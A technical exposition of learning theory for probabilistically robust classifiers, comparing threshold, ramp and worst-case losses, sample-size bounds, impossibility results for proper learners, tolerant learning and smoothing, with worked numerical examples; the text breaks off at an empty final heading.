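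| Classifier | Switch regions where it outputs −1 | Error share at c₁ | Error share at c₂ | Threshold loss at c₁, c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 10% | 10% | 0, 0 |
| B | one near c₁ | 11% | 10% | 1, 0 |
| C | one near c₂ | 10% | 11% | 0, 1 |
| D | the other one near each centre | 11% | 11% | 1, 1 |

All four loss patterns occur, so the loss class has VC dimension at least 2. The class of classifiers itself has VC dimension 1 and cannot label any two inputs in all four ways. Inputs in the shared 10% regions always get the label −1, and inputs outside all the regions always get +1. Two inputs in D's switch regions always get the same label, and two inputs in the switch regions of different classifiers never both get −1.

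With m centres, each ball needs 2^(m−1) switch regions, which must all fit in the 90% of the ball outside the shared region. For 30 centres, that means about 537 million regions, each covering less than two billionths of the ball. If a classifier errs on just one of them, the threshold loss still jumps from 0 to 1, while a Lipschitz loss barely changes, which is why Lipschitz losses avoid the failure.

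The example depends on the exact tolerance. At ρ = 0.12, all four classifiers have zero loss on both centres, and at ρ = 0.05 they all have a loss of 1, so at either tolerance they are tied. Raman and colleagues therefore build a different class for each ρ.

### From loss patterns to failure

In the two-centre class, a learner can return A, which has zero loss on both centres. Raman and colleagues rule this out with the counting argument that Montasser and colleagues used for the worst case. They start with 3m centres and keep only the classifiers that have a loss of 1 on exactly m of them. The data come from 2m of the centres, all equally likely and all labelled +1. Some classifier in the class has a loss of 1 only on the other m centres, so its average loss is zero.

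A proper learner has to return a classifier that fails on m centres, so it should choose centres that never occur. Suppose the data distribution covers 2m of the 3m centres, chosen at random, and the learner has a sample of m examples. The sample contains at most m different centres, so at least 2m are missing from it. At least half of the missing centres are in the data distribution, but the learner can't tell which, since the label is always +1. On average, at least m/2 of the failures therefore fall on the 2m centres that occur. These are equally likely, so the average loss is at least 1/4.

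Since this is an average over the possible sets of 2m centres, at least one set gives the learner an expected loss of 1/4 or more. On that set, the loss exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its average would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. The figure of 1/7 is cautious, since a classifier that fails on m centres has a loss of at most 1/2 here, and using 1/2 instead of 1 in the same calculation raises the bound to 1/3.

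With m = 100, there are 300 centres, and the data come from 200 of them. A sample of 100 examples contains about 79 different centres because of repeats. Of the 221 centres not in the sample, 121 can occur in the data, so about 55 of the 100 failures fall on those 121. The average loss is therefore about 27%, even though a classifier with zero loss exists.

A large enough sample would solve this problem, because it would contain all 200 centres. To rule out every sample size, Raman and colleagues build one class from infinitely many groups of centres, one for each sample size m. Each classifier belongs to one group and also fails on more than a share ρ of the perturbations of every centre in every other group, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong group. The VC dimension is still at most 1. For any sample size a proper learner uses, some group is too large, and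 the learner's error on that group is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

### A class on which the threshold loss is easy

Robey and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their Proposition 4.2, for any constant ρ₀ below 1/2, they construct a class on which the worst-case loss needs a sample size proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while a threshold loss with ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀ needs only a constant number of examples for a given accuracy. They adapted the class from Montasser and colleagues, replacing single bad points with small regions. They use about log₂(1/ρ₀) centres and make the regions so small that each classifier's errors never cover more than a share ρ₀ of any ball.

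For ρ₀ = 0.01, the class has 8 centres, and each ball contains 128 regions that each cover at most 0.125% of it. Under the worst-case loss, an error in any region counts, so all 2^8 loss patterns occur and the loss class has VC dimension 8. Under the threshold loss, the errors always stay within the tolerance, so every classifier has a loss of 0 on examples labelled +1 and a loss of 1 on examples labelled −1.

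All the classifiers are therefore equally good under the threshold loss, so a learner can return any of them without looking at the data. Robey and colleagues measure sample size as the number of examples needed to estimate the lowest achievable loss. For this class, that means estimating how common the label −1 is, which takes a constant number of examples for any required accuracy. They give the loss class a VC dimension of 1, but the correct value is 0 because all the classifiers produce the same losses. The proposition is true, but the threshold loss needs less data here because it makes the choice of classifier irrelevant.

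Robey and colleagues overstate the saving by calling it exponential. The worst-case loss class has VC dimension 8 for ρ₀ = 0.01 and 21 for ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶. The class also contains finitely many classifiers, so ERM can learn it even under the worst-case loss, given enough data.

The proposition is consistent with the impossibility theorem because neither result applies to all classes. Robey and colleagues prove that some class is easy under the threshold loss, and Raman and colleagues prove that some class is impossible for proper learners. The two constructions are very similar. In the easy class, the errors are small enough to fit within the tolerance. The impossible class adds a shared region that uses up the tolerance, so the same kind of small error determines the loss.

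Neither result settles what happens with a particular neural network. In both constructions, the classifiers differ only on small regions scattered through the balls, and nobody would choose such a class in practice. The impossibility also requires infinitely many perturbations, since with a finite perturbation set ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension under either loss. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any specific network architecture has a real gap between proper and improper learning. They note that researchers had already seen adversarially trained networks do much worse under attack on new data than on their training data, even when the gap in ordinary error was small. This fits the theory, but too small a sample could produce the same gap.

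## Working out how much data a Lipschitz loss needs

The small regions that make proper learners fail under the threshold loss have little effect on a Lipschitz loss. In the class with two centres, where the error shares are 10% and 11%, the threshold loss with ρ = 0.1 jumps from 0 to 1, while a ramp loss with a tolerance of 0.2 rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The difference in ramp loss shrinks as the class grows, and with 30 centres it is less than one hundred-millionth between any two classifiers. A learner can then return any classifier in the class and be nearly optimal under the ramp loss.

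### The theorem

Raman and colleagues prove that something similar holds for every class of finite VC dimension d. For any loss with Lipschitz constant L, any G and any μ, ERM returns a classifier whose average loss is within ε of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples n is of order

$$\frac{d\,L^2\ln(L/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Ordinary classification needs (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so the price of the relaxed loss is the factor L² ln(L/ε). The size of G and the shape of μ do not appear at all. (The paper's lemma on uniform convergence prints ln(L/δ) in this place, but its proof gives ln(L/ε).)

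### Rademacher complexity

The proof can't count loss patterns, as in the previous section, because a Lipschitz loss can take any value between its extremes. It uses Rademacher complexity instead, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Each training example gets a sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, from a fair coin, and the complexity of a class F is

$$\mathfrak{R}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

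A single function has complexity 0, since on average it matches half of the coin flips. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 has complexity 1. The thermometer cutoffs lie in between. On two different temperatures, they match three of the four sign patterns exactly, for a score of 1 each. On the fourth pattern, +1 for the lower reading and −1 for the higher, their best score is 0. Averaging the four scores gives a complexity of 3/4. It falls to about 0.15 with 100 readings and 0.016 with 10,000.

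Low complexity implies uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average of every loss in the class differs from its true average by at most 2𝔑 plus a term of order c√(ln(1/δ)/n), where c is the largest value of the loss. For losses between 0 and 1, c is 1. For a loss with a wider range, the ln(1/δ) in the theorem should be multiplied by c².

### The proof

What remains is to show that the complexity of the losses shrinks as n grows. The losses are a function ℓ of the margins, and a result of Ledoux and Talagrand, the contraction principle, makes it possible to remove ℓ at the cost of a factor L. Fix every sign except that of the first example, and let A(h) be the sum of the other examples' terms for classifier h, whose margin on the first example is t. The average over the first coin flip, leaving out the factor 1/n, is

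$$\tfrac12\sup_{h,h'}\big[A(h)+A(h')+\ell(t)-\ell(t')\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\sup_{h,h'}\big[A(h)+A(h')+L\,|t-t'|\big]$$

Swapping h and h′ leaves A(h) + A(h′) unchanged, so we can replace L|t − t′| with Lt − Lt′ without changing the supremum. The result is the expression we would get if the loss on the first example were L·t. Repeating this step replaces ℓ(t) with L·t for every example, so the complexity of the losses is at most L times the complexity of the margins. This argument doesn't work for the threshold loss, which has no finite L.

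The margin on example i is the label yᵢ times the average of h(g(xᵢ)) over perturbations g. Multiplying a fair coin by a label gives another fair coin, so the labels drop out, and the complexity of the margins is

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(g(x_i))\Big]\Big]$$

By Jensen's inequality, moving the average over g outside the supremum gives an upper bound, so it is enough to bound the complexity for each fixed g. For example, suppose there are two perturbations, and one classifier scores 0.3 on the first and 0.1 on the second, while another scores 0.1 and 0.3. Each classifier averages 0.2, so the maximum of the averages is 0.2, while the average of the maxima is 0.3.

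For a fixed g, the perturbed inputs g(x₁), …, g(xₙ) are n inputs, which a class of VC dimension d can label in at most about (en/d)^d ways, far fewer than 2ⁿ. The best of N patterns matches random signs with an average score of at most √(2 ln N / n), so the complexity is at most of order √(d ln(n/d)/n). For 100 thermometer readings there are 101 patterns and the bound is 0.30, about twice the true value. Because the same bound holds for every g, it also holds for the average over g, however many perturbations there are. The argument fails for the worst-case loss because the attacker can choose a different g for each example.

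The complexity of the losses is thus at most of order L√(d ln(n/d)/n). Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives the theorem's bound. ERM then succeeds for the same reason as in ordinary classification.

*From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) cites Ben Yaacov's 2009 result that averaging over a family of function classes gives a class that is still PAC learnable, provided one bound on the fat-shattering dimension (a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions) holds for every class in the family. The classifiers composed with each perturbation g form such a family, so this result from outside the robustness literature supports the averaging step.

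### What the bound costs for each loss

The table gives the leading term of the bound, dL² ln(L/ε)/ε², for d = 10 and ε = 0.05, without the theorem's unspecified constants. Every loss is on a scale from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.05 means the same thing in each row.

| Loss | L | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 0.5 | 2,300 |
| Squared | 1 | 12,000 |
| Exponential | 1.16 | 17,000 |
| Ramp, ρ = 0.1 | 5 | 460,000 |
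| Tilted, τ = 5 | 14.7 | 4.9 million |
| Ramp, ρ = 0.01 | 50 | 69 million |

The confidence term ln(1/δ)/ε² adds about 1,200 examples when δ is 0.05. This matters mainly for the average-case loss. The squared and exponential losses penalise rare failures less than the average-case loss does, but their bounds are higher because they are steepest where failures are most common.

Halving ρ doubles L and slightly more than quadruples the bound. As ρ goes to 0, the bound goes to infinity. This is expected, because in that limit the ramp loss becomes the worst-case loss, under which proper learners fail on some classes.

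These are upper bounds, and Raman and colleagues give no matching lower bound, so ERM may need fewer than 69 million examples. A sharper standard bound on the Rademacher complexity of a VC class, of order √(d/n), removes the factor ln(L/ε) and lowers the figures for the two ramps to 100,000 and 10 million.

The absolute numbers are useless for deep networks. A network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the leading term is at least 11.5 million examples even for the average-case loss. The bounds are more useful for comparing losses on the same class, but only if the factor L² is right.

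### Does a steep loss really cost L²?

It doesn't, at least for losses between 0 and 1. The reason is a counting argument from Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*. Their attacker chooses among k probability distributions for each example, and the loss is the largest of the k resulting error shares. With k = 1 this is the average-case loss. Their learner draws m perturbations from each distribution and minimises the loss on the draws. It is a proper learner, and it needs a number of examples of order

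$$\frac{d\ln(mk/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With n examples there are nmk perturbed inputs, which the class can label in at most about (nmk)^d ways. The loss depends only on these labels, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of possible labelings, so a large m adds very little to the number of training examples needed.

Ahmadi and colleagues do not consider the ramp loss, but their count also applies to it, because a ramp loss computed from m random draws depends only on which draws the classifier gets wrong. This estimate differs from the exact ramp loss by at most 1/√(ρm) on average, so 1/(ρε²) draws per example keep the discrepancy within ε. For ε = 0.05, this is 4,000 draws at ρ = 0.1 and 40,000 at ρ = 0.01. With d = 10, the leading term is then about 45,000 examples at ρ = 0.1 and 54,000 at ρ = 0.01. Making the tolerance ρ ten times as strict therefore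 raises the leading term by a fifth, whereas the theorem's bound rises 150-fold.

The factor L² therefore comes from the contraction step, and the learning problem itself doesn't require it. A stricter requirement still takes more resources, mostly computation. At ρ = 0.01, drawing 40,000 perturbations for each of 54,000 examples produces about 2.2 billion perturbed inputs.

The number of examples must grow as ρ shrinks. We can show this by replacing each bad point in Montasser and colleagues' class with 30 centres with a region that covers 2⁻²⁹ of its ball, just under two billionths. If ρ is also 2⁻²⁹, an error on a single region gives a ramp loss of 1, so the ramp loss and the worst-case loss are equal on this class. The counting argument from the previous section then applies, so any proper learner with 10 examples has an average loss of at least 1/4 on some data distribution. Larger versions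 of the class show that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ρ). For fixed VC dimension and ε, this matches the logarithm in the upper bound.

### Finite perturbation sets

If G contains only K perturbations, ERM succeeds even under the worst-case loss. The key lemma is from Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, and Raman and colleagues extend it to the threshold loss. In both cases, the number of examples is of order

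$$\frac{d\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof adds every perturbed copy of the n examples to the sample, which makes nK inputs. The class can label these in at most (nK)^d ways, and the labels determine the losses, so there are at most (nK)^d loss patterns. Producing all 2ⁿ patterns therefore requires 2ⁿ ≤ (nK)^d. For d = 10 and K = 100, this fails when n exceeds 137, so the loss class has VC dimension at most 137. The argument doesn't use the tolerance ρ, so the bound is the same for every ρ.

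For small sets, this removes the statistical reason for using a Lipschitz loss. If the perturbations are rotations by whole degrees from −30 to 30, then K = 61 and ln K ≈ 4.1, which gives a leading term of about 16,000 for d = 10 and ε = 0.05. The learner can also try all 61 rotations instead of sampling them. The logarithmic dependence on K applies to learners that return a single classifier, while the main bound of Attias and colleagues, for a learner that may randomise over several classifiers, grows roughly in proportion to K.

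The set of small pixel changes is also finite. For CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255, there are K = 17^3,072 possible changes, so ln K is 3,072 × ln 17 ≈ 8,700. In the theorem's bound for the ramp loss, the corresponding factor L² ln(L/ε) is about 17,000 at ρ = 0.01, so this ramp's guarantee is no better than the one for the worst-case loss. The ramp's guarantee is better only with the counting argument, which reduces its factor to about 14.

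### What remains of the impossibility result

The impossibility theorem for proper learners does not apply to digital images, because it requires infinitely many perturbations. But the factor ln K is not just an artefact of the proof. A ball of 17^3,072 images has enough points for a version of Montasser and colleagues' class with more than 12,500 centres. This class still has VC dimension 1, yet for some data distribution a proper learner with 4,000 examples has an average worst-case loss of at least 1/4. A few dozen examples would be enough to get below 1/4 under ordinary classification error. So for digital images, the result is about how much data proper learners need, which can be far more than ordinary learning needs.

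Improper learners don't need this extra data because they don't have to return one classifier from the class. Montasser points out that his bagging method removes the factor ln K when some classifier in the class has zero loss. The method of Hanneke and Shaeiri doesn't need that assumption, and the leading term of its sample size bound is 4,000 for d = 10 and ε = 0.05.

Many classes may never have this problem. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper learner succeeds under the worst-case loss if both the class and its set of margins have finite VC dimension. Here, a classifier's margin means the set of inputs that some perturbation can move across its decision boundary. For a thermometer cutoff of 37.8 and errors of up to 0.2 degrees, the margin is the interval from 37.6 to 38.0. Intervals of a fixed width have VC dimension 2, so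 the condition holds. The condition fails for Montasser and colleagues' class, where the margins can pick out any subset of the centres.

According to the paper, the condition holds for most natural classes and perturbations. If so, the impossibility result is a weak argument against the worst-case loss for a typical class, and the case for a Lipschitz loss has to rest more on clean accuracy or computational requirements. The condition is hard to use for deep networks because it requires a bound on the VC dimension of the margins as well as of the network.

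### When perturbations simplify the class

The theorem requires a finite VC dimension, but Raman and colleagues show that learning under a Lipschitz loss can succeed without one. Their example uses classifiers on the number line that output the sign of sin(ωx), one for each frequency ω. This class has infinite VC dimension because, for every n, there is a set of n points that can be labeled in any way by choosing a suitable ω. Each perturbation multiplies the input by a number c drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.

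Since sine is odd, c and −c give opposite outputs, so the average output is 0 whenever the input and the frequency are both nonzero. Frequency 0 gives a classifier that always outputs +1. Averaging therefore reduces the infinitely many classifiers to two functions, and ERM needs only on the order of (L² + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to choose between them.

Learning is easy in this example because every classifier except the constant one has the same loss on every nonzero input. Each errs on exactly half of the input's perturbations, so its average-case loss is 1/2 whatever the labels are, and its ramp loss is 1 for any ρ up to 1/2. If half of the examples have the label −1, the constant classifier's average loss is also 1/2. The learner is guaranteed a loss close to the lowest in the class, but here the lowest is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

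A milder perturbation can simplify the class without making it useless. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 10 and the perturbation adds a random shift of up to 0.5 either way. A classifier with a frequency above 32 changes its output so quickly that its average over the shifts is always within 0.1 of zero, so it errs on between 45% and 55% of the perturbations of every input. Low-frequency classifiers rarely change their output and keep margins close to 1 on most inputs. The loss therefore favours classifiers that vary slowly, so the learner needs less data. But if the correct labels alternate quickly, this preference rules out the classifiers that are accurate on unperturbed inputs.

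## What the learned classifier guarantees under stricter losses

ERM with a ramp loss returns a classifier whose average ramp loss is close to the lowest in the class. Users usually want something more concrete, such as a limit on the share of images where the classifier fails on more than 10% of perturbations, or on the share that an attacker can turn into errors. The ramp loss already provides the first limit because it is never below the threshold loss with the same tolerance. With ρ = 0.1, an average ramp loss of 0.03 means that the classifier fails on more than 10% of perturbations for at most 3% of images. Comparing the learned classifier with the best one in the class under a stricter loss takes more work.

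### Sandwich uniform convergence

Raman and colleagues make this comparison with a lemma called sandwich uniform convergence. It applies to a lenient loss ℓ₁, a strict loss ℓ₂ and a middle loss ℓ̃, all between 0 and 1, with ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ̃ ≤ ℓ₂ for every classifier and every example. If the middle loss has uniform convergence and the learner minimises the strict loss on the sample, then with high probability the learned classifier's true lenient loss is at most ε above the lowest true strict loss in the class.

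Let ĥ be the learned classifier and h* the classifier with the lowest true strict loss. E stands for the true average and Ê for the sample average. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\ell_1(\hat h)] &\le \mathbb{E}[\tilde\ell(\hat h)] \le \hat{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde\ell(\hat h)] + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le \hat{\mathbb{E}}[\ell_2(\hat h)] + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\\
&\le \hat{\mathbb{E}}[\ell_2(h^*)] + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le \mathbb{E}[\ell_2(h^*)] + \varepsilon
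\end{aligned}$$

The first and third steps use the order of the losses. The second uses uniform convergence of the middle loss, and the fourth holds because ĥ minimizes the strict loss on the sample. The last step involves only h*, which does not depend on the sample, so a standard bound on the average of independent numbers is enough. This bound adds a term of order ln(1/δ)/ε² to the sample size.

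The learner never computes the middle loss, which only has to exist. The lemma bounds only the lenient loss of ĥ. It doesn't require uniform convergence for the strict loss, so ĥ may have a strict loss near zero on the sample and a high one on new data.

### Competing at a stricter tolerance

The threshold loss can defeat every proper learner when the learned classifier and its competitors face the same tolerance. Raman and colleagues prove that ERM succeeds if the competitors face a slightly stricter one. The learner minimises the threshold loss at a tolerance ρ* below ρ. The share of examples on which its classifier fails on more than ρ of perturbations is then at most ε above the lowest threshold loss in the class at ρ*. The middle loss is a ramp that starts at ρ*:

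$$\tilde\ell = \min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{p-\rho^*}{\rho-\rho^*}\Big)\Big)$$

With ρ* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this ramp is 0 up to an error share of 5%, 0.5 at 7.5%, and 1 at 10% and above. Its slope in p is 1/(ρ − ρ*) = 20, so its Lipschitz constant L is 10. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the leading term of the sample size is about 2.1 million.

Another middle loss gives a much smaller figure. Each example has a list of roughly d/0.025² = 16,000 perturbations on which every classifier's error rate is within 0.025 of its true p. This loss counts an example as lost if the classifier fails on more than 7.5% of the list. An example with p above 0.1 is always lost, and one with p of at most 0.05 never is, so this loss also fits between the two threshold losses. The classifier's labels on the 16,000 perturbed copies determine the loss, so the counting argument for finite perturbation sets gives a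 leading term of about 39,000 examples.

A gap between 0.1 and 0.12 would be enough for the two-centre class from the impossibility proof, because no classifier in that class fails on more than 11% of a centre's perturbations.

The drawback is a weaker benchmark. For example, one classifier might fail on 8% of the perturbations of every image, while another fails on all perturbations of 10% of images and on none of the rest. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first has a threshold loss of 0. At 0.05, its loss is 1, so the second is better, with a loss of 0.1. The theorem then guarantees only a loss of at most 0.1 + ε at tolerance 0.1, even though the first classifier achieves 0 there.

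The threshold loss is also hard to minimise directly with gradient-based training, because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. The learner can minimise the middle ramp instead. ERM finds a classifier whose average ramp loss is close to the lowest in the class. That lowest value is no higher than the lowest average threshold loss at ρ*, so the same guarantee follows.

### From worst-case training to random perturbations

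The ordinary ramp, min(p/ρ, 1), lies between the threshold loss at ρ and the worst-case loss, so the lemma applies to robust ERM, which minimises the worst-case loss on the sample. The share of examples on which its classifier fails for more than a fraction ρ of perturbations exceeds the lowest worst-case loss in the class by at most ε. The sample size in Raman and colleagues' bound grows as 1/ρ², up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, its leading term is the same as for the ramp loss, 460,000 examples at ρ = 0.1 and 69 million at ρ = 0.01. They also suggest using the bound to find the smallest ρ that a given sample supports. Ignoring the unspecified constants, this is about 0.27 for 50,000 examples and 0.034 for 5 million.

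These figures are also higher than necessary. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* uses a net, which is a short list of perturbations on which every classifier with an error share of at least ρ makes at least one mistake. A list of order (d/ρ) ln(1/ρ) perturbations per example is enough. The loss that is 1 if the classifier fails anywhere on the list is at least the threshold loss and at most the worst-case loss, and using it lowers the leading term to about 22,000 examples at ρ = 0.1 and 34,000 at ρ = 0.01.

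The guarantee holds for any μ that doesn't depend on the training sample, and the learner doesn't need to know μ. If someone chose μ after seeing the classifier and concentrated it on the classifier's failures, every image on which an attacker can fool the classifier would have an error share of 1. The guarantee would then be a worst-case one, which no proper learner can give for every hypothesis class.

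Minimising the ramp loss gives the same guarantee for the μ used in training, because the lowest ramp loss in the class is no higher than the lowest worst-case loss. It can be much lower. For example, a classifier that fails on 1% of the perturbations of every image has a worst-case loss of 1 but a ramp loss of 0.1 at ρ = 0.1. The statistical advantage of worst-case training here is that one classifier has the guarantee for every μ.

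Adversarial training approximately minimises the worst-case loss, so it should also make networks more robust to random perturbations, and *PRBench* mentions anecdotal evidence that it does. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* supports the same prediction. It derives a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer under random perturbation, and training to raise this bound is adversarial training with reweighted examples. The theorem can't precisely predict how robust a real network will be, because attacks find only approximate worst cases and its bound is too loose to be useful for networks with a large VC dimension. The guarantee is also weak when even the best network in the class has a high worst-case loss. If that loss is 40%, the theorem allows slightly more than 40% of images to fail on more than ρ of random perturbations.

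### Why a low ramp loss does not stop an attacker

There is no similar guarantee in the other direction. Suppose inputs are points in the plane, and a perturbation moves a point to a random position in the disc of radius 1 around it. All examples are labelled +1 and lie more than 2 units apart, so their discs don't overlap. The classifier outputs +1 everywhere except in a small hole of radius s centred half a unit to the right of each example. Each hole covers a fraction s² of its disc.

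| Radius of the hole | Error share p | Ramp, ρ = 0.1 | Ramp, ρ = 0.01 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The classifier labels every unperturbed example correctly, but an attacker fools it every time by moving the point half a unit to the right. A smaller ρ doesn't help, because for any ρ a small enough hole makes the ramp loss negligible. The same is true of every L-Lipschitz loss on the margin. Since t = 1 − 2p, an error share of p changes the loss by at most 2Lp from its value for a perfect classifier, so the bounded slope that makes learning possible also means that small holes barely change the loss.

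In high dimensions, even a straight decision boundary has the same effect as these holes. In the plane, a boundary 0.1 units from an example cuts off about 44% of its disc, so the ramp loss is 1 for any tolerance up to that share. If the perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image are uniform in a Euclidean ball of 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary at a tenth of the radius cuts off about one perturbation in 70 million. With ρ = 0.01 the ramp loss is then about 0.0000014, although an attacker needs only a tenth of the allowed distance to change the prediction.

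### Tolerant learning

A proper learner can sometimes give a worst-case guarantee if its competitors face a larger perturbation set. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) introduced this setting, called tolerant learning, in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*. The learned classifier faces perturbations of radius r, and the competitors face radius (1 + γ)r. If r is 8/255 and γ is 1/8, the competitors face radius 9/255. Ashtiani et al. argue that requiring a learner to match the best classifier at a single radius makes little sense, because nobody knows exactly how large a "small" perturbation is.

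The simplest learner adds random noise to the training points, runs ERM, and then labels each test point by a majority vote of the classifier's outputs around it. Practitioners already used both steps. The paper proves that this works if some classifier in the class has zero loss at the larger radius, and that it can fail without the tolerance γ. But the sample size grows exponentially with the input dimension. A second, more complicated learner needs a sample size that grows only linearly with the dimension, and it doesn't require a classifier with zero loss. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) later extended tolerant learning to inputs with any notion of distance, with a bound that depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the input space.

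Neither of the 2022 learners is proper. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gives a proper learner for regular classes, in which every point lies inside a ball of some fixed radius on which the classifier's output is constant. This condition rules out tiny holes and includes classifiers with smooth decision boundaries. Any misclassified perturbation then lies in a ball of misclassified points, so a fine enough finite grid of perturbations contains one of them. The loss on the grid lies between the worst-case losses on the original and enlarged sets. The sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of grid points, and so roughly in proportion to the dimension.

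Their learner runs robust ERM on a set enlarged by a random amount of up to γ. The randomness makes it unlikely that the enlarged set is only slightly larger than a size at which the lowest achievable loss jumps. The sandwich lemma makes the randomness unnecessary, and Raman and colleagues train on the larger set directly. They require each perturbation in the smaller set to belong to a ball of radius r that lies within the larger set and on which the classifier's output doesn't change. Linear classifiers meet this condition if the learner trains at radius 3r and faces perturbations of radius r, because a step of length r from any perturbed point, directly away from the decision boundary, reaches the centre of a ball of radius r that lies on one side of the boundary. This example is only an illustration, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that robust ERM learns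 linear classifiers under round perturbation balls without any tolerance.

Tolerance can also make learning easy by weakening the benchmark until any learner can meet it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that proper learning fails even for linear classifiers in the plane for some strange perturbation sets. Every boundary in their class passes within a distance W of the origin, and each perturbation set is a collection of small arcs on a circle slightly larger than W. They arrange the arcs so that every classifier fails on at least a third of the possible examples, and a proper learner can't tell from the sample which third will never occur. If we enlarge each set by more than the gaps between its arcs, it covers the whole circle. Every classifier then fails on every example, so the benchmark loss is 1.

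### Smoothing a single classifier

Without regularity, tolerance isn't enough for proper learning. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* describes a class of VC dimension 1 whose classifiers fail at isolated points arbitrarily close to certain examples. The worst-case loss is then the same at every positive radius, so evaluating the competitors at a larger radius doesn't change their loss.

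The paper's solution is to run robust ERM at the larger radius and then smooth the result. The smoothed classifier gives each test point the original classifier's majority label in a ball of radius γr around it. Isolated failures disappear because they never form a majority. The learner is called "almost proper" because its output is generally outside the class, but only as a result of the smoothing step. The proof is another sandwich argument. The smoothed classifier's worst-case loss at radius r is at most the original classifier's loss on a net, which is at most the original classifier's worst-case loss at radius (1 + γ)r.

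The argument also shows when a low ramp loss is enough to guarantee a low worst-case loss after smoothing. Suppose γ = 1 and the inputs lie in the plane. If the smoothed classifier is wrong somewhere within r of an example, the original classifier is wrong on at least half of a disc of radius r. That disc lies inside the disc of radius 2r around the example and has a quarter of its area, so the error share p in the larger disc is at least 1/8. The average ramp loss at radius 2r with ρ = 1/8 is therefore an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's worst-case loss at radius r. In the example with the holes, the largest hole has an error share of 4%, which is below 1/8, so smoothing over half a unit gives a classifier that is right after any move of up to half a unit. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, ρ would have to be 2^−3,073, or about 10^−925, and no practical amount of random sampling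 can detect failures that rare.

Smoothing after robust ERM avoids this difficulty because the learner searches for failures instead of sampling them. The dimension affects the sample size only through a logarithm, which multiplies the VC dimension by about 3,072 × ln(1 + 1/γ), or 6,750 for γ = 1/8. The factor for robust ERM without tolerance on digital images is about 8,700, so a tolerance of one grey level in eight saves little data.

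Montasser's bagging and the method of Hanneke and Shaeiri need no tolerance, and their sample sizes don't depend on the input dimension. But both may need many runs of robust ERM, while tolerant learning needs only one. However, the smoothed classifier must evaluate the network many times for each test input.

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner can give a full worst-case guarantee for classes with a finite projection number, when some classifier in the class has zero worst-case loss. The projection number is the smallest k of at least 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection disagree with it. For the thermometer cutoffs k is 2, because a majority vote of cutoffs is itself a cutoff. For example, the majority vote of 37.5, 37.8 and 38.2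 is 37.8. The sample size needed grows in proportion to d·k ln k. The class on which proper learners fail has no finite projection number, because none of its members matches the error-free majority vote.

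## Predicting the cost in clean accuracy

A low ramp loss limits how often a classifier fails on random perturbations, but it doesn't automatically limit the clean error. To predict the drop in clean accuracy, we therefore have to start with what the loss measures at the original input.

### A classifier that is wrong on every clean input

Suppose the data are two points in the plane, labelled −1 and +1, whose perturbation discs do not overlap. A classifier labels everything in each disc correctly except the data point itself. A uniform random perturbation lands exactly on the data point with probability zero, so the error share p is 0 for both points. The ramp loss is therefore 0 for every tolerance ρ, yet the clean error is 100%. Bungert and colleagues call such points pathological and give an example with one such point. The worst-case loss doesn't have this gap, because the allowed perturbations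 include leaving the input unchanged.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and in that many dimensions the part of a ball within half its radius contains only about 10^−925 of the volume. A classifier could therefore be wrong on an image and on everything within half the perturbation radius of it, and random sampling from the perturbation ball would not reveal this.

The clean error exceeds the average error share by at most the total variation distance between the original data and the randomly perturbed data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and the bound holds because "the classifier is wrong" is an event. For ρ up to 1, the ramp loss is at least the error share p, so the clean error also exceeds the average ramp loss by at most this distance.

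If each class is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in 3,072 dimensions and the noise has radius 1, the distance is at most 0.0064, so the clean error is at most 0.64 percentage points above the average ramp loss. For photographs, noise makes smooth areas grainy, so noisy images are easy to tell from clean ones. The distance is therefore probably close to 1, which would make the bound useless. Bungert and colleagues found images that a CIFAR-10 network trained to be probabilistically robust misclassified, even though it classified most perturbed versions of them correctly, but such images were rare.

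### Adding the clean loss

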